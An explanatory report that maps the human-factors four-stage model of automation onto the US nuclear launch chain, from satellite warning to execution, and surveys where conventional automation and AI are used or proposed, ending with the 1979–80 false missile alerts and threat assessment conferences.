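# Stages of automation in nuclear command: sensing, analysis, selection and execution

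## The four stages of automation and the steps from missile warning to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures and equipment through which a state directs its nuclear forces. In the United States, NC3 links early-warning satellites and radars, command posts and radio networks to the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, and links the president to the crews who would carry out the order. NC3 has used computers since the 1950s. US commanders now want to add artificial intelligence, and much of the public argument about that plan is over whether a person will still make the decision to launch. But that decision comes late in a chain of steps. People or machines must first notice a missile, work out what it is and where it is going, and tell the president. After the decision, they must send the order and fire. Human-factors researchers,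 who study how people work with machines, have a well-known way of dividing such a chain into four stages.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Their four-stage model sorts automation by the stage of human information processing that it assists or replaces:

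- Information acquisition: sensing, registering and filtering raw data.
- Information analysis: combining the data and inferring what is happening or will happen.
- Decision selection: generating options and choosing among them.
- Action implementation: carrying out the chosen option.

Acquisition and analysis are the upstream stages, and selection and implementation are the downstream ones. A car's navigation unit automates the upstream stages by finding the car's position and predicting traffic without the driver's help. Downstream, it only suggests a route, which the driver may ignore, and it does not steer.

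The level of automation is how much of one stage the machine does, from nothing to everything. For choosing and acting, the model uses a ten-step scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. In paraphrase:

1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts.
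2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out that recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

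Up to level 5 nothing happens without a person's consent. At level 6 silence starts to count as consent.

These ten steps fit acquisition and analysis poorly, because at those stages there is no proposal yet to approve or veto. For these stages, the model has only a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic. At the low end of acquisition, a machine points a sensor where a person tells it to. Higher up, it ranks the returns and highlights some of them, and higher still, it filters them, so the operator sees only what passes the filter. In analysis, a simple tool extends a track to show where an object will be in five minutes, while a more automated one reduces many inputs to a single value, such as a probability of attack.

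A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) applied the model to military command and gave the example of THAAD, a US Army system that shoots down ballistic missiles. Its automation is fairly high in acquisition, analysis and selection but low in implementation, so a person controls the firing. Calling THAAD a human-controlled weapon because of that last stage is true but leaves out most of what the machine does.

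Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to choose the level of automation for each stage by looking first at its effects on the operator. The designer picks a provisional level and asks whether it reduces the operator's mental workload or adds the chore of managing the machine, whether the operator still knows what is going on (situation awareness), whether the operator stops checking a machine that is usually right (complacency), and whether the operator could still do the job after years of watching the machine do it (skill loss). The designer adjusts the level accordingly, then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. Risk here is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. Even a very rare error can therefore rule out a high level of automation if the harm is great enough, and a mistaken nuclear launch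 is about as harmful as an error can be.

The advice for high-risk decisions differs by stage. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's summary, designers can automate the upstream stages to a very high level without much loss in human performance, particularly where the algorithms are highly reliable. They should automate decisions that involve lethality or safety only to a moderate level, and the operator should take part in the steps that lead up to the final decision as well as make it. Formulas such as "a human in the loop" tend to leave out the operator's role in those earlier steps.

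Laboratory evidence partly supports treating the stages differently. The 2007 paper describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants looked at a simulated battlefield, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. In one condition the software only listed possible pairings, with distances and similar facts. In three others it gave advice by ranking all the pairings, showing the top three or showing only the best one. The advice was correct either 80 or 60 percent of the time. Correct advice improved accuracy more than the plain list did, and it helped more when it narrowed the choice further. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell drastically in all three advice conditions but not with the plain list. It fell further at 80 percent reliability than at 60, presumably because people check less when a machine is rarely wrong. Crocoll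 and Coury had found a similar difference in an air-defence task in 1990. Automation bias is the usual term for this tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence.

The result is only partly reassuring. The three kinds of advice correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4 on the scale, where the person still makes every choice, so leaving the choice to the participants did not protect them from bad advice. The information display that held up so well was a mild form of automation, which showed facts and left the participant to weigh them. A warning system that reports high confidence in an attack also belongs to the analysis stage, but it has already weighed the evidence, and the experiment did not test anything like that.

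### Why the chain has a clock

Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists four things the US system has to do: detect and characterize an attack; convene the president and senior advisers to assess it and decide on a response; send the president's authenticated decision to the forces; and keep control of whatever forces survive. The first three follow the order of the four stages, and the last concerns the aftermath. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components in the system, many of them decades old. They also describe the "always/never" requirement that the whole system has to meet, under which the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order.

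The short warning time makes the two halves of that requirement hard to reconcile. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from the other side of the world reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the coast in about 15, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). The 400 or so US ICBMs are obvious targets because they sit in fixed silos. To use them before they are lost, a president has to order launch under attack, which means launching after commanders judge a warning to be real but before the incoming warheads destroy the forces. Records from the National Security Archive (2019) show that prompt launch has been part of US strategy since the late 1970s, and critics have often objected that it risks an accidental launch. Submarines at sea face no such deadline, so much of the hurry described below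 would go away if the United States had only submarines.

The government publishes the functions of NC3 and names its main sensors and command posts, and missile flight times are common knowledge, but the government does not publish how many minutes each step takes. The fullest public account is Blair (2019), *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, which gives a timeline for a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair knew the subject as a former Minuteman launch officer and a researcher at Princeton. He also co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and he wanted to end launch on warning, so he had a reason to stress how little time there is. His figures are an expert's reconstruction, but they have become the standard ones. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quoted him when it told Congress how quickly the forces would carry out an order.

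### From the first detection to the launch

All the minutes that follow count from the moment the Russian missiles leave the ground, and unless another name appears they are Blair's estimates.

At about minute one, an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of a missile, whose engines burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite sends the data straight to warning teams at several sites. The main sites are NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. No person takes part in the sensing. The coverage has gaps. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

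By minute four, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. This is the first round of attack characterization, the judgment of whether an attack is under way, by whom, how large and against what. It takes the crews three minutes. Blair writes that they must assess some event every day, often a civilian or military missile launch. By his account, the process has also gone further. Missile firings or launch preparations by North Korea and other countries have triggered emergency conferences, and on several occasions presidents have received notice of a possible attack that was still ambiguous. No president has responded to such a warning with a launch order, so the crews know the last steps only from exercises.

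If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes four and nine and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. The threat assessment conference, the emergency call in which commanders judge whether a warning may be a real attack, also takes place at some point in this period, though Blair's timeline does not list it separately. At minute nine the STRATCOM commander starts to brief the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences, and recommends an option. This briefing, which covers the end of the analysis stage and the start of the selection stage, lasts about a minute, or as little as 30 seconds in some high-threat situations.

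Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes ten and fifteen. The warning teams then confirm the attack, and computers update the predicted impact areas. Seeking confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles is called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault or unusual lighting that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other.

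Published accounts disagree about when this check happens. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system issues an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timeline, the president hears about the attack and the options for responding before ground radars have detected anything. The two-sensor rule may apply to the final confirmation rather than the first call, but the open literature does not settle this. If Blair's order is right, the conversation about retaliation begins when only one kind of sensor has detected the attack.

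The president then has about seven minutes, until about minute seventeen, to take in the updates, consult and choose. Blair gave six minutes or less in his 2018 article. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to check for a false alarm and to launch the ICBMs. A page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, gives 18 to 28 minutes, but this is the whole flight time minus only the time needed to launch, which is two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. The president would have only what remains of that after detection, assessment and the conference.

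The president normally chooses from options that planners wrote in advance. A preplanned option takes minutes to execute, whereas a new one could take hours or days. The president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to execute, and the war room verifies the president's identity using a code on a card called the "biscuit". This takes about half a minute. The president needs nobody's consent, and the defense secretary does not confirm the order, contrary to a common belief.

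From minute 18 to minute 20, the war room formats the order and transmits it to all the forces at once. The message is shorter than a tweet and contains the war plan, the time to begin, the codes that unlock the weapons, and an authentication code that the crews compare with one in their own safe. ICBM crews check the code, set their missiles to the chosen targets, unlock them and send the launch signals by minute 22. The missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30, so on this schedule the last ICBMs launch barely in time. Submarines start firing at minute 35 or later.

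Blair's figures for this last part vary between publications. In 2018 he wrote that as many as 400 missiles would leave their silos less than five minutes after the president's order, while the 2019 timeline implies nearly ten minutes for the last of them. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying that the ICBMs fire in two minutes and the submarines in fifteen, and that no one can reverse the order. A difference of a few minutes would matter a great deal to a president, but Blair's accounts agree on the sequence of steps.

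The estimates also assume the slower kind of attack. In Blair's timeline, ten minutes pass before the STRATCOM commander finishes the briefing, and more than four pass between the president's order and the first ICBM launch. A missile from a nearby submarine would arrive in 15 minutes, leaving almost no time to deliberate. The people in the chain would have to skip or shorten some steps, and warning and assessment take most of the time.

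### The steps set against the stages

Blair does not use the four-stage model, so matching his steps to its stages requires interpretation. The last column lists possibilities, some of which already exist in some form. Saltini and colleagues mention software that characterizes threats from sensor data, presents options and composes launch messages once a person has decided.

| Step | Minutes after launch (Blair's estimates) | Stage | Who acts | What a machine could do |
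|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection | 0–1 | Information acquisition | Satellites sense; warning crews receive the data | Pick out missile exhaust and discard other heat sources |
| First attack characterization | 1–4 | Information analysis | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM | Combine tracks, identify the missile type, give a confidence level |
| Notification and conference | 4–9 | Information analysis | Commanders, duty officers, then the president and advisers | Raise the alert at a preset threshold; summarise the evidence |
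| Briefing on threat and options | 9–10 | Information analysis and decision selection | STRATCOM commander | Draft the options, estimate casualties, recommend one |
| Radar confirmation | 10–15 | Information acquisition and analysis | Radar crews and warning teams | Match radar tracks to satellite tracks; update impact areas |
| Choice of option | 10–17 | Decision selection | President | Rank the options or, at the top of the scale, choose |
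| Authentication and launch order | 17–20 | Action implementation | President and Pentagon war room | Check identity; compose and send the order |
| Execution | 20–27 for ICBMs; 35 onward for submarines | Action implementation | Missile and submarine crews | Set targets, unlock and fire without a crew |

The steps do not follow the stages in order. Radar data arrives after the president has heard the options, so the process returns to acquisition in the middle of selection. Critics of the four-stage model emphasize such loops. Cortino and Murphy also expect the official functions of NC3 to blur together in a crisis. Mapping the steps to the stages is still good enough for asking where a machine would be used and whom it would replace.

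In the selection stage, automation would replace the staff long before it replaced the president. Planners have already reduced the possible responses to a short menu, and the STRATCOM commander recommends one item from it. If a computer made that recommendation instead, the selection stage would be at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the president would have the same powers as before.

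Many people carry out the later steps, but they do not reconsider the warning. Crews check that an order is authentic, for which they need only a matching code. They have no radar data and no duty to ask for any. Blair compared the reaction to an apparent attack, from the bottom of the chain to the top, to a "rote enactment of a prepared script". People also make mistakes at this stage. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. The crews at the end of the chain guard against unauthorized launch, the "never" half of the requirement, but do little to prevent an authorized launch in response to a false warning. Only the warning teams, the commanders on the call and the president can catch that error, and on Blair's figures they have about 17 minutes.

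The map raises the questions of which stages AI enters first, and whether control moves with it if it enters sensing and analysis while people still select and execute. Formal authority does not move, because only the president can order a launch, whether a sergeant or an algorithm reads the satellite data. Effective control, meaning how far the outcome depends on a person's own judgment, is harder to locate, because a president with seven minutes, or two, cannot redo the analysis and has to decide how much to trust it.

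## Which stages use automation now, and where AI is entering

Cortino and Murphy describe how, in the late 1950s, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, linked early-warning systems to the centres that directed interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. Sensing and analysis therefore had a good deal of automation long before anyone proposed adding machine learning, so whether "AI is already in NC3" depends a lot on what the speaker counts as AI.

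In rule-based automation, engineers write the rules, such as raising an alert if a heat source is brighter than some value and moves in a certain way. In machine learning, a program works out its own rule from many examples. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) counts both as AI. It adds that planners of nuclear systems have favoured programs with transparent and predictable reasoning, such as deterministic ones, which always give the same output for the same input. A trained neural network whose settings no longer change is also deterministic, so determinism doesn't quite separate the two kinds. In practice, an engineer can point to the rule behind a rule-based alert but usually can't do so for a neural network. Officials and analysts write a great deal about plans, which are easy to mistake for systems in service.

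### Sensing and analysis

Missile warning today runs largely on written rules. According to Mishra and Reiner, software uses satellite and radar data to identify a launch and work out its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators to validate. Saltini and colleagues write that the system automatically generates, classifies and escalates an alert when a heat signature or trajectory crosses a preset threshold. Software in the US Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system also combines the raw feeds and gives a first characterization of the threat. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current detection and tracking as semi-automated, which seems right. In the four-stage model, acquisition is almost fully automatic and analysis is fairly highly automated, but a crew checks the machine's inference before it goes further.

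Missile-defence radars have a harder task because they must distinguish a warhead from the objects travelling with it. The AN/TPY-2 radar does this with algorithms, and its manufacturer, Raytheon, advertises more precise discrimination in the version it delivered in May 2025. Saltini and colleagues repeat the claim but don't explain whether the software learns from data or follows written rules.

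The clearest case of AI already used in warning is Pathfinder, a NORAD capability that combines data from military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner, relying on a 2021 report in the trade outlet C4ISRNET, write that it can draw on more than 300 sensors. The data had previously stayed in separate systems, so nobody at NORAD saw all of it together. Combining it is a form of information analysis, and operators can now assess threats faster. However, this account comes from NORAD and is five years old. Mishra and Reiner present Pathfinder as an aid to detecting incoming nuclear weapons, but NORAD also watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, and they give no evidence that Pathfinder contributes to the crews' first report on a possible nuclear attack.

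They also list uses that come before any launch: image-recognition software that monitors mobile launchers and submarines, and language software that searches diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. The support for these uses is weaker, because several references are general explanations of the techniques from companies such as IBM and Microsoft, and the text switches between describing what the software could do and what it already does.

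The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) gives much more weight to this early period. Citing government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, the magazine argues that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which are efforts to predict a missile launch and disable the weapon beforehand. The phrase seems to have first appeared in public in a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, before the current enthusiasm for AI. If the magazine is right, AI enters before minute zero of Blair's timeline, in intelligence work that could affect how commanders interpret a later warning.

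In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies to propose a Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. The software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor data with classified intelligence reports to give a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), it must let users see or query data within five seconds of its arrival, and preferably within two. It must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute normally and bursts of roughly 5 gigabytes a minute. It must also classify objects that are close together, even when the data is degraded.

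The output would include alerts with confidence scores. Military Times reported that these alerts must support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". As these terms are usually used, an analyst in the loop has to act before anything follows from the alert, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and an automated workflow continues without either person. If the alert led to an action, the three modes would correspond roughly to level 5, level 6 and level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The unit also wants the software to pass results directly to other machines for automated command and control.

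The request covers space and missile threats in general, not nuclear command specifically. Military Times discussed it alongside the wars involving Ukraine and Iran, where air-defence crews have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. It is also only a request. Companies had until 24 September to respond, and a successful prototype may lead to a production contract without another competition. Still, a confidence-scored missile alert is very close in form to the report that NORAD and STRATCOM crews have three minutes to make, by Blair's figures. Software that met the five-second limit could show crews its score and leave them nearly all of that time to decide whether they agreed.

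Contractors are also adding AI to missile defence. Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026, and BAE has teamed up with Scale AI. These partnerships are evidence of demand for AI that interprets sensor data, but they are not evidence that any nuclear warning centre uses it.

### Choosing a response

Besides the software that presents response options to commanders, existing programs track which nuclear forces are ready, so staff don't have to ask each unit. Saltini and colleagues describe both as ways of automating information processing, and neither requires machine learning as they describe it.

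U.S. Strategic Command wants to add AI to decision support. In a 2024 speech, a speaker for the command said it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex, time-sensitive situations. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would speed up human decision-making but stay subordinate to human authority. Saltini and colleagues point out that his was the first annual posture statement to have a section on NC3 and AI. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not directly mention AI.

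In a less noticed passage of his statement, Cotton said that STRATCOM needed data scientists who knew AI, and that he saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". This suggests that STRATCOM did not yet have such tools in service.

"Decision support" is also ambiguous, because it covers two stages. Saltini and colleagues describe it as beginning with fusing sensor data, which is analysis, and ending with recommending courses of action, which is selection. The term therefore covers both a tool that tidies up the map on a commander's screen and one that recommends a nuclear strike. An announcement that STRATCOM is developing decision support doesn't show how much of the selection stage it plans to automate.

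In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the Pentagon should have AI models that predict how Chinese leaders would react to US military action. In his example, which uses illustrative numbers, the US attacks a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68 percent chance that China responds with large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance that it does nothing, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii.

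So far this is analysis, because the model only predicts what will happen. But Peters would also let a commander ordered to carry out a nuclear strike give the model a set of options. The model would estimate which was most likely to end the conflict and which was most likely to provoke a full-scale nuclear response. This ranks the options, so it belongs to selection. Peters wants commanders to treat the result as one input and opposes giving AI authority over targets or courses of action. He doesn't explain how anyone would check the percentages, and there has never been a nuclear exchange to check them against.

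Adaptive targeting would automate more of the selection stage. Traditional planning software works from flight profiles and logistics that planners set in advance. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to generate, evaluate and reorder strike options continuously as new intelligence arrives. This is appealing because preparing a new option can otherwise take hours or days. But the president might then choose from options that software had rewritten during the crisis and that planners had barely had time to study.

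Saltini and colleagues cite the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the essential functions of NC3, as a sign that the United States is moving in this direction. This is weak evidence of a move toward AI, because planners can also adapt plans with ordinary software.

### Sending and carrying out the order

The execution stage has used automation for decades, and not only in the software that composes launch messages. In 1961 the United States developed the Emergency Rocket Communications System, an ICBM-launched device that would broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to transmit an order.

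AI could next help route messages. A launch order may travel by land line, satellite or aircraft radio, and in a war an enemy will try to jam or destroy these links. Software could find a working path faster than an operator could. Saltini and colleagues write that AI already has an important role in this, but the same passage describes existing systems as ripe for AI and names none that uses it. AI routing therefore looks more like a plan than current practice. A routing program does not decide whether to send an order or what the order contains, but it could do serious harm by losing or delaying one, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

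Retargeting involves two stages. Choosing a new target for a missile is selection, while calculating the flight path and setting the missile to follow it is execution. Computers have long done the calculation. If an AI system reordered the targets and also sent the new settings to the launch crews, it would carry out both stages, and crews who check only that an order is authentic could not spot a bad choice.

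Some uses of AI don't fit any of the stages. Mishra and Reiner mention programs that predict equipment failures and help train operators. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp give cybersecurity for NC3 as an example of ongoing work. These programs keep the chain working but aren't part of the judgment about an attack.

| Stage | Conventional automation in service | AI reported in service | Plans, proposals and requests |
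|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Launch detection at preset thresholds | Image recognition for launchers and submarines, with little public detail | Better separation of close objects (Synthesis Engine) |
| Information analysis | First characterization of a threat | Pathfinder | Confidence-scored alerts (Synthesis Engine) |
| Decision selection | Display of options and consequences | No clear public example | STRATCOM's decision support tools; Peters's reaction models; adaptive targeting |
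| Action implementation | Message composition; flight-path calculation | No clear public example | AI message routing; faster retargeting |

### Why warning and decision support might come first

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published the primers by Saltini and colleagues and by Mishra and Reiner. Saltini and colleagues expect AI's main roles to be in strategic warning and decision support, with a secondary role in adaptive targeting. They rank these roles by importance, but the ranking also works as a forecast of where AI will appear first.

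Their case rests partly on official priorities. Cotton emphasized AI's ability to process large streams of intelligence and surveillance data quickly, and the Nuclear Posture Review contains hints of the same priority. They also argue that the technology suits the task. Sensors produce more data than people can read in the time available, and software that combines several kinds of sensor data could tell real warheads from decoys, reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. Cortino and Murphy note that hypersonic glide missiles are harder to track than older missiles and leave leaders less time to decide. The United States is also replacing many of its old warning and decision-support systems, which gives engineers a chance to build AI into the new ones. Because people would keep the final decision, these uses are easier to defend in public than AI that picks targets.

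The evidence on warning fits this forecast fairly well. Pathfinder has worked on sensor data since at least 2021, and the Synthesis Engine request would extend the same approach to space and missile threats. Older automation in the United States followed a similar order. The Soviet Union, however, automated the end of the chain early with Perimeter, a system for getting a launch order through after an attack on the leadership.

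The forecast is harder to test for decision support because the term is ambiguous. If it means a fused picture of the situation, Pathfinder counts and the forecast has already come true. If it means recommending a response, the public evidence consists of a statement that STRATCOM was developing tools in 2024 and proposals such as Peters's. A forecast of analysis first and selection later would fit better than one that groups all decision support with warning. It would also need to include cybersecurity and maintenance, which are missing from the ranking but may be further along than anything in the launch chain.

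The test isn't independent either, because Saltini and colleagues built their forecast partly on STRATCOM's statements, and much of the evidence for checking it also comes from the Pentagon. Officials have good reason to talk about better warning and keep quiet about targeting, so the public record might look much the same even if AI were entering warning and targeting at the same speed.

### How far integration has gone

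In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI had already begun to be integrated into NC3. They cited STRATCOM's statements and two partnerships. OpenAI had agreed to let cleared researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories test its reasoning models on advanced research, including nuclear scenarios. Anthropic had a classified collaboration with the Department of Energy and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that oversees those laboratories, to evaluate its Claude models in the nuclear domain.

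These partnerships don't support the conclusion very well. The three laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, but they don't run the warning centres or brief the president. OpenAI described its part as helping to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials, and Anthropic wanted to find out how language models might contribute to nuclear security risks or help to address them. A laboratory could do all of this without any model being used in NC3. The details are secret, so such use remains possible, but the partnerships are much better evidence of research than of integration.

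The Institute for Security and Technology's later publications are more cautious. In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner, two of the three people who wrote the July primer, wrote that the AI going into NC3 was narrow, meaning that each program did one specific task. In December, the Institute's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) described advanced tools as ones that would "potentially integrate" with future NC3 systems. Cortino and Murphy's list of modernization programmes, which the Institute published in May 2026, includes new infrared satellites, command aircraft, communications satellites and missiles but no AI programme. They discuss AI mainly as something an adversary might use to corrupt sensor data or disrupt orders. None of this contradicts the July claim outright. The list is condensed and covers mostly large hardware, so it could easily omit a software upgrade.

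Scharre and Depp, by contrast, said in June 2026 that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, remembers a similar attitude in the previous administration. In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Nukes and AI*, he describes people in the nuclear field asking why they should take up AI when they had so many other problems. ChinaTalk, however, introduces the interview by saying that AI is "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning.

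Other recent statements show interest more than progress. At STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in summer 2026, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, described modernizing NC3 and integrating AI as among the tasks under way, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. A paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) argues that modernization must integrate AI while ensuring meaningful human control. John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general whom Peters quotes, warned in 2025 about the risks of much faster nuclear decisions and less human involvement in launch. Someone could share that worry and still accept AI in maintenance or satellite image analysis. People who disagree about whether AI is "in" nuclear command may be thinking of different parts of the system.

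AI could also enter NC3 gradually even if it is a low priority there, because most NC3 systems serve conventional as well as nuclear missions. Saltini and colleagues call this the entanglement problem and worry mainly that an adversary could mistake a conventional action for a nuclear one. Entanglement also means that the Pentagon could buy an AI tool for conventional missile defence or intelligence, and the tool's output could reach nuclear warning crews without anyone having started a nuclear AI programme. The Synthesis Engine could take this route, though nothing public indicates that it will.

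Judging by the public evidence, narrow AI probably already helps with analyzing some warning data and with supporting tasks such as cybersecurity, while large general-purpose models have no confirmed role in the launch chain. Saltini and colleagues may be right about cutting-edge AI, but in 2025 they were inferring their conclusion from intentions and laboratory research.

### China, Russia, Britain and France

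The United States publishes testimony, budgets and requests to industry, so its plans are far easier to follow than other countries' plans. A lack of disclosed AI projects in another country is poor evidence that it has none.

China may be able to adopt AI in nuclear command faster than the United States. Saltini and colleagues describe its NC3 system as much simpler than the US one, with no need to fit new technology to Cold War hardware, but they don't identify a Chinese AI system in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association reports that an official Chinese paper refers to improving "strategic early warning, command and control", though the passage doesn't mention AI. Using AI to interpret warning data would be consistent with China's 2024 agreement with the United States, which says that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons but doesn't cover warning.

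Russia's nuclear command system, like the American one, is large, decades old and under a single decision-maker, so Russia has the same difficulty adding modern software to old equipment. Unlike the United States, Russia has a history of automating the later stages, through Perimeter. But Perimeter predates modern AI, and its existence doesn't show whether Russia now uses machine learning in warning or command.

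Public information about Britain and France is more useful on their nuclear forces than on their software. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France has submarines and aircraft. Neither has missiles in fixed silos, so a few extra seconds of warning should matter less to them than to the United States. But Britain hosts one of the US early-warning radars, so a change in how US software interprets that radar's data could affect a warning that Britain shares, even if Britain put no AI into its own nuclear command.

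## How automated attack assessment shapes the threat assessment conference

Officials judge missile warnings in an emergency conference call. The best public evidence about these calls comes from 1979 and 1980, when US warning computers falsely reported several Soviet attacks. Congress investigated, and the government later declassified many of the memos officials wrote at the time. The computers followed written rules and used no machine learning, but they already did most of the sensing and much of the analysis. The records therefore show how people on these calls reacted when automated warnings were wrong.

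### Three kinds of conference

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes three escalating conference calls that linked four command posts: NORAD; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its backup at Fort Ritchie.

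| Conference | Who convened it | Who joined | What it had to answer | Held in 1979 | Held January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Pentagon duty officer, in the June 1980 alarms | Duty officers at the four posts | Do the data show a threat to North America? | 1,544 routine; 78 on possible threats | 2,159 routine; 69 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Pentagon center, usually once the NORAD commander saw a possible threat | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | What is the threat, and what must the forces do to survive it? | 2 | 2 |
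| Missile attack | NORAD commander | All senior officials, including the president | How should the United States respond? | 0 | 0 |

Missile display conferences took place about four times a day in 1979 and twelve times a day in the first half of 1980. Hart and Goldwater do not explain the increase. Most of the conferences dealt with harmless heat sources or with a change in a sensor's position or settings. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up things in the atmosphere and on the ground that resembled one.

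The president did not take part in a threat assessment conference. If NORAD's confidence was medium or high, the call immediately moved to a missile attack conference, and the senior officer on the line could ask the president to join.

Real missiles set off only one of the four threat assessment conferences. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading for North America. The conference of 3 October 1979 began after a radar at Mount Hebo mistook a rocket body about to fall out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Those of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 began after computers displayed attacks that no sensor had detected. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, adds a fifth conference on 6 June 1980. But two memos from that month, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert*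 (1980) and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), both say that the 6 June alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference.

There had been other threat assessment conferences before 1979. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) records one that lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found a computer error in a radar system. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, noted that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start. This radar came late in the warning sequence, so other sensors should have detected a real attack first.

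Much less is public about today's conferences. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, mentions that the Joint Chiefs redefined the conferences after the June alarms, so the old sequence may not match the present one. In Blair's modern timeline, officers still notify the president at medium or high confidence. Global Zero's (2020) version of that timeline adds that the Pentagon center may ask the defense secretary for approval to notify the president and start an emergency conference. If the secretary is unavailable, the center may go directly to the president or to a White House contact.

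### From sensor data to a stated confidence

The satellites compared each heat source with the signatures of Soviet missiles they had observed before. NORAD's computers combined satellite and radar data, estimated where the missiles would land and sent warning messages to the other posts. GAO counted 84 computers in this system, with over 10 million software instructions. NORAD sent what GAO calls "confidence assessments" with the messages.

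A person judged how much confidence to place in an attack assessment. Hart and Goldwater write that a missile display conference ended when the NORAD commander decided whether all the available data pointed to a threat. Neither they nor GAO mentions a formula for that decision. The commander's staff could see which sensors had detected something and could phone the sensor sites.

The other posts could check some of NORAD's work. Data from the satellites and from the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles went directly to all four posts, as well as through NORAD. Data from the other radars, including the northern ones that would be first to detect Soviet ICBMs, went only to NORAD. SAC could therefore check a report of submarine-launched missiles against its own data, but it had to rely on NORAD for radar tracks of ICBMs.

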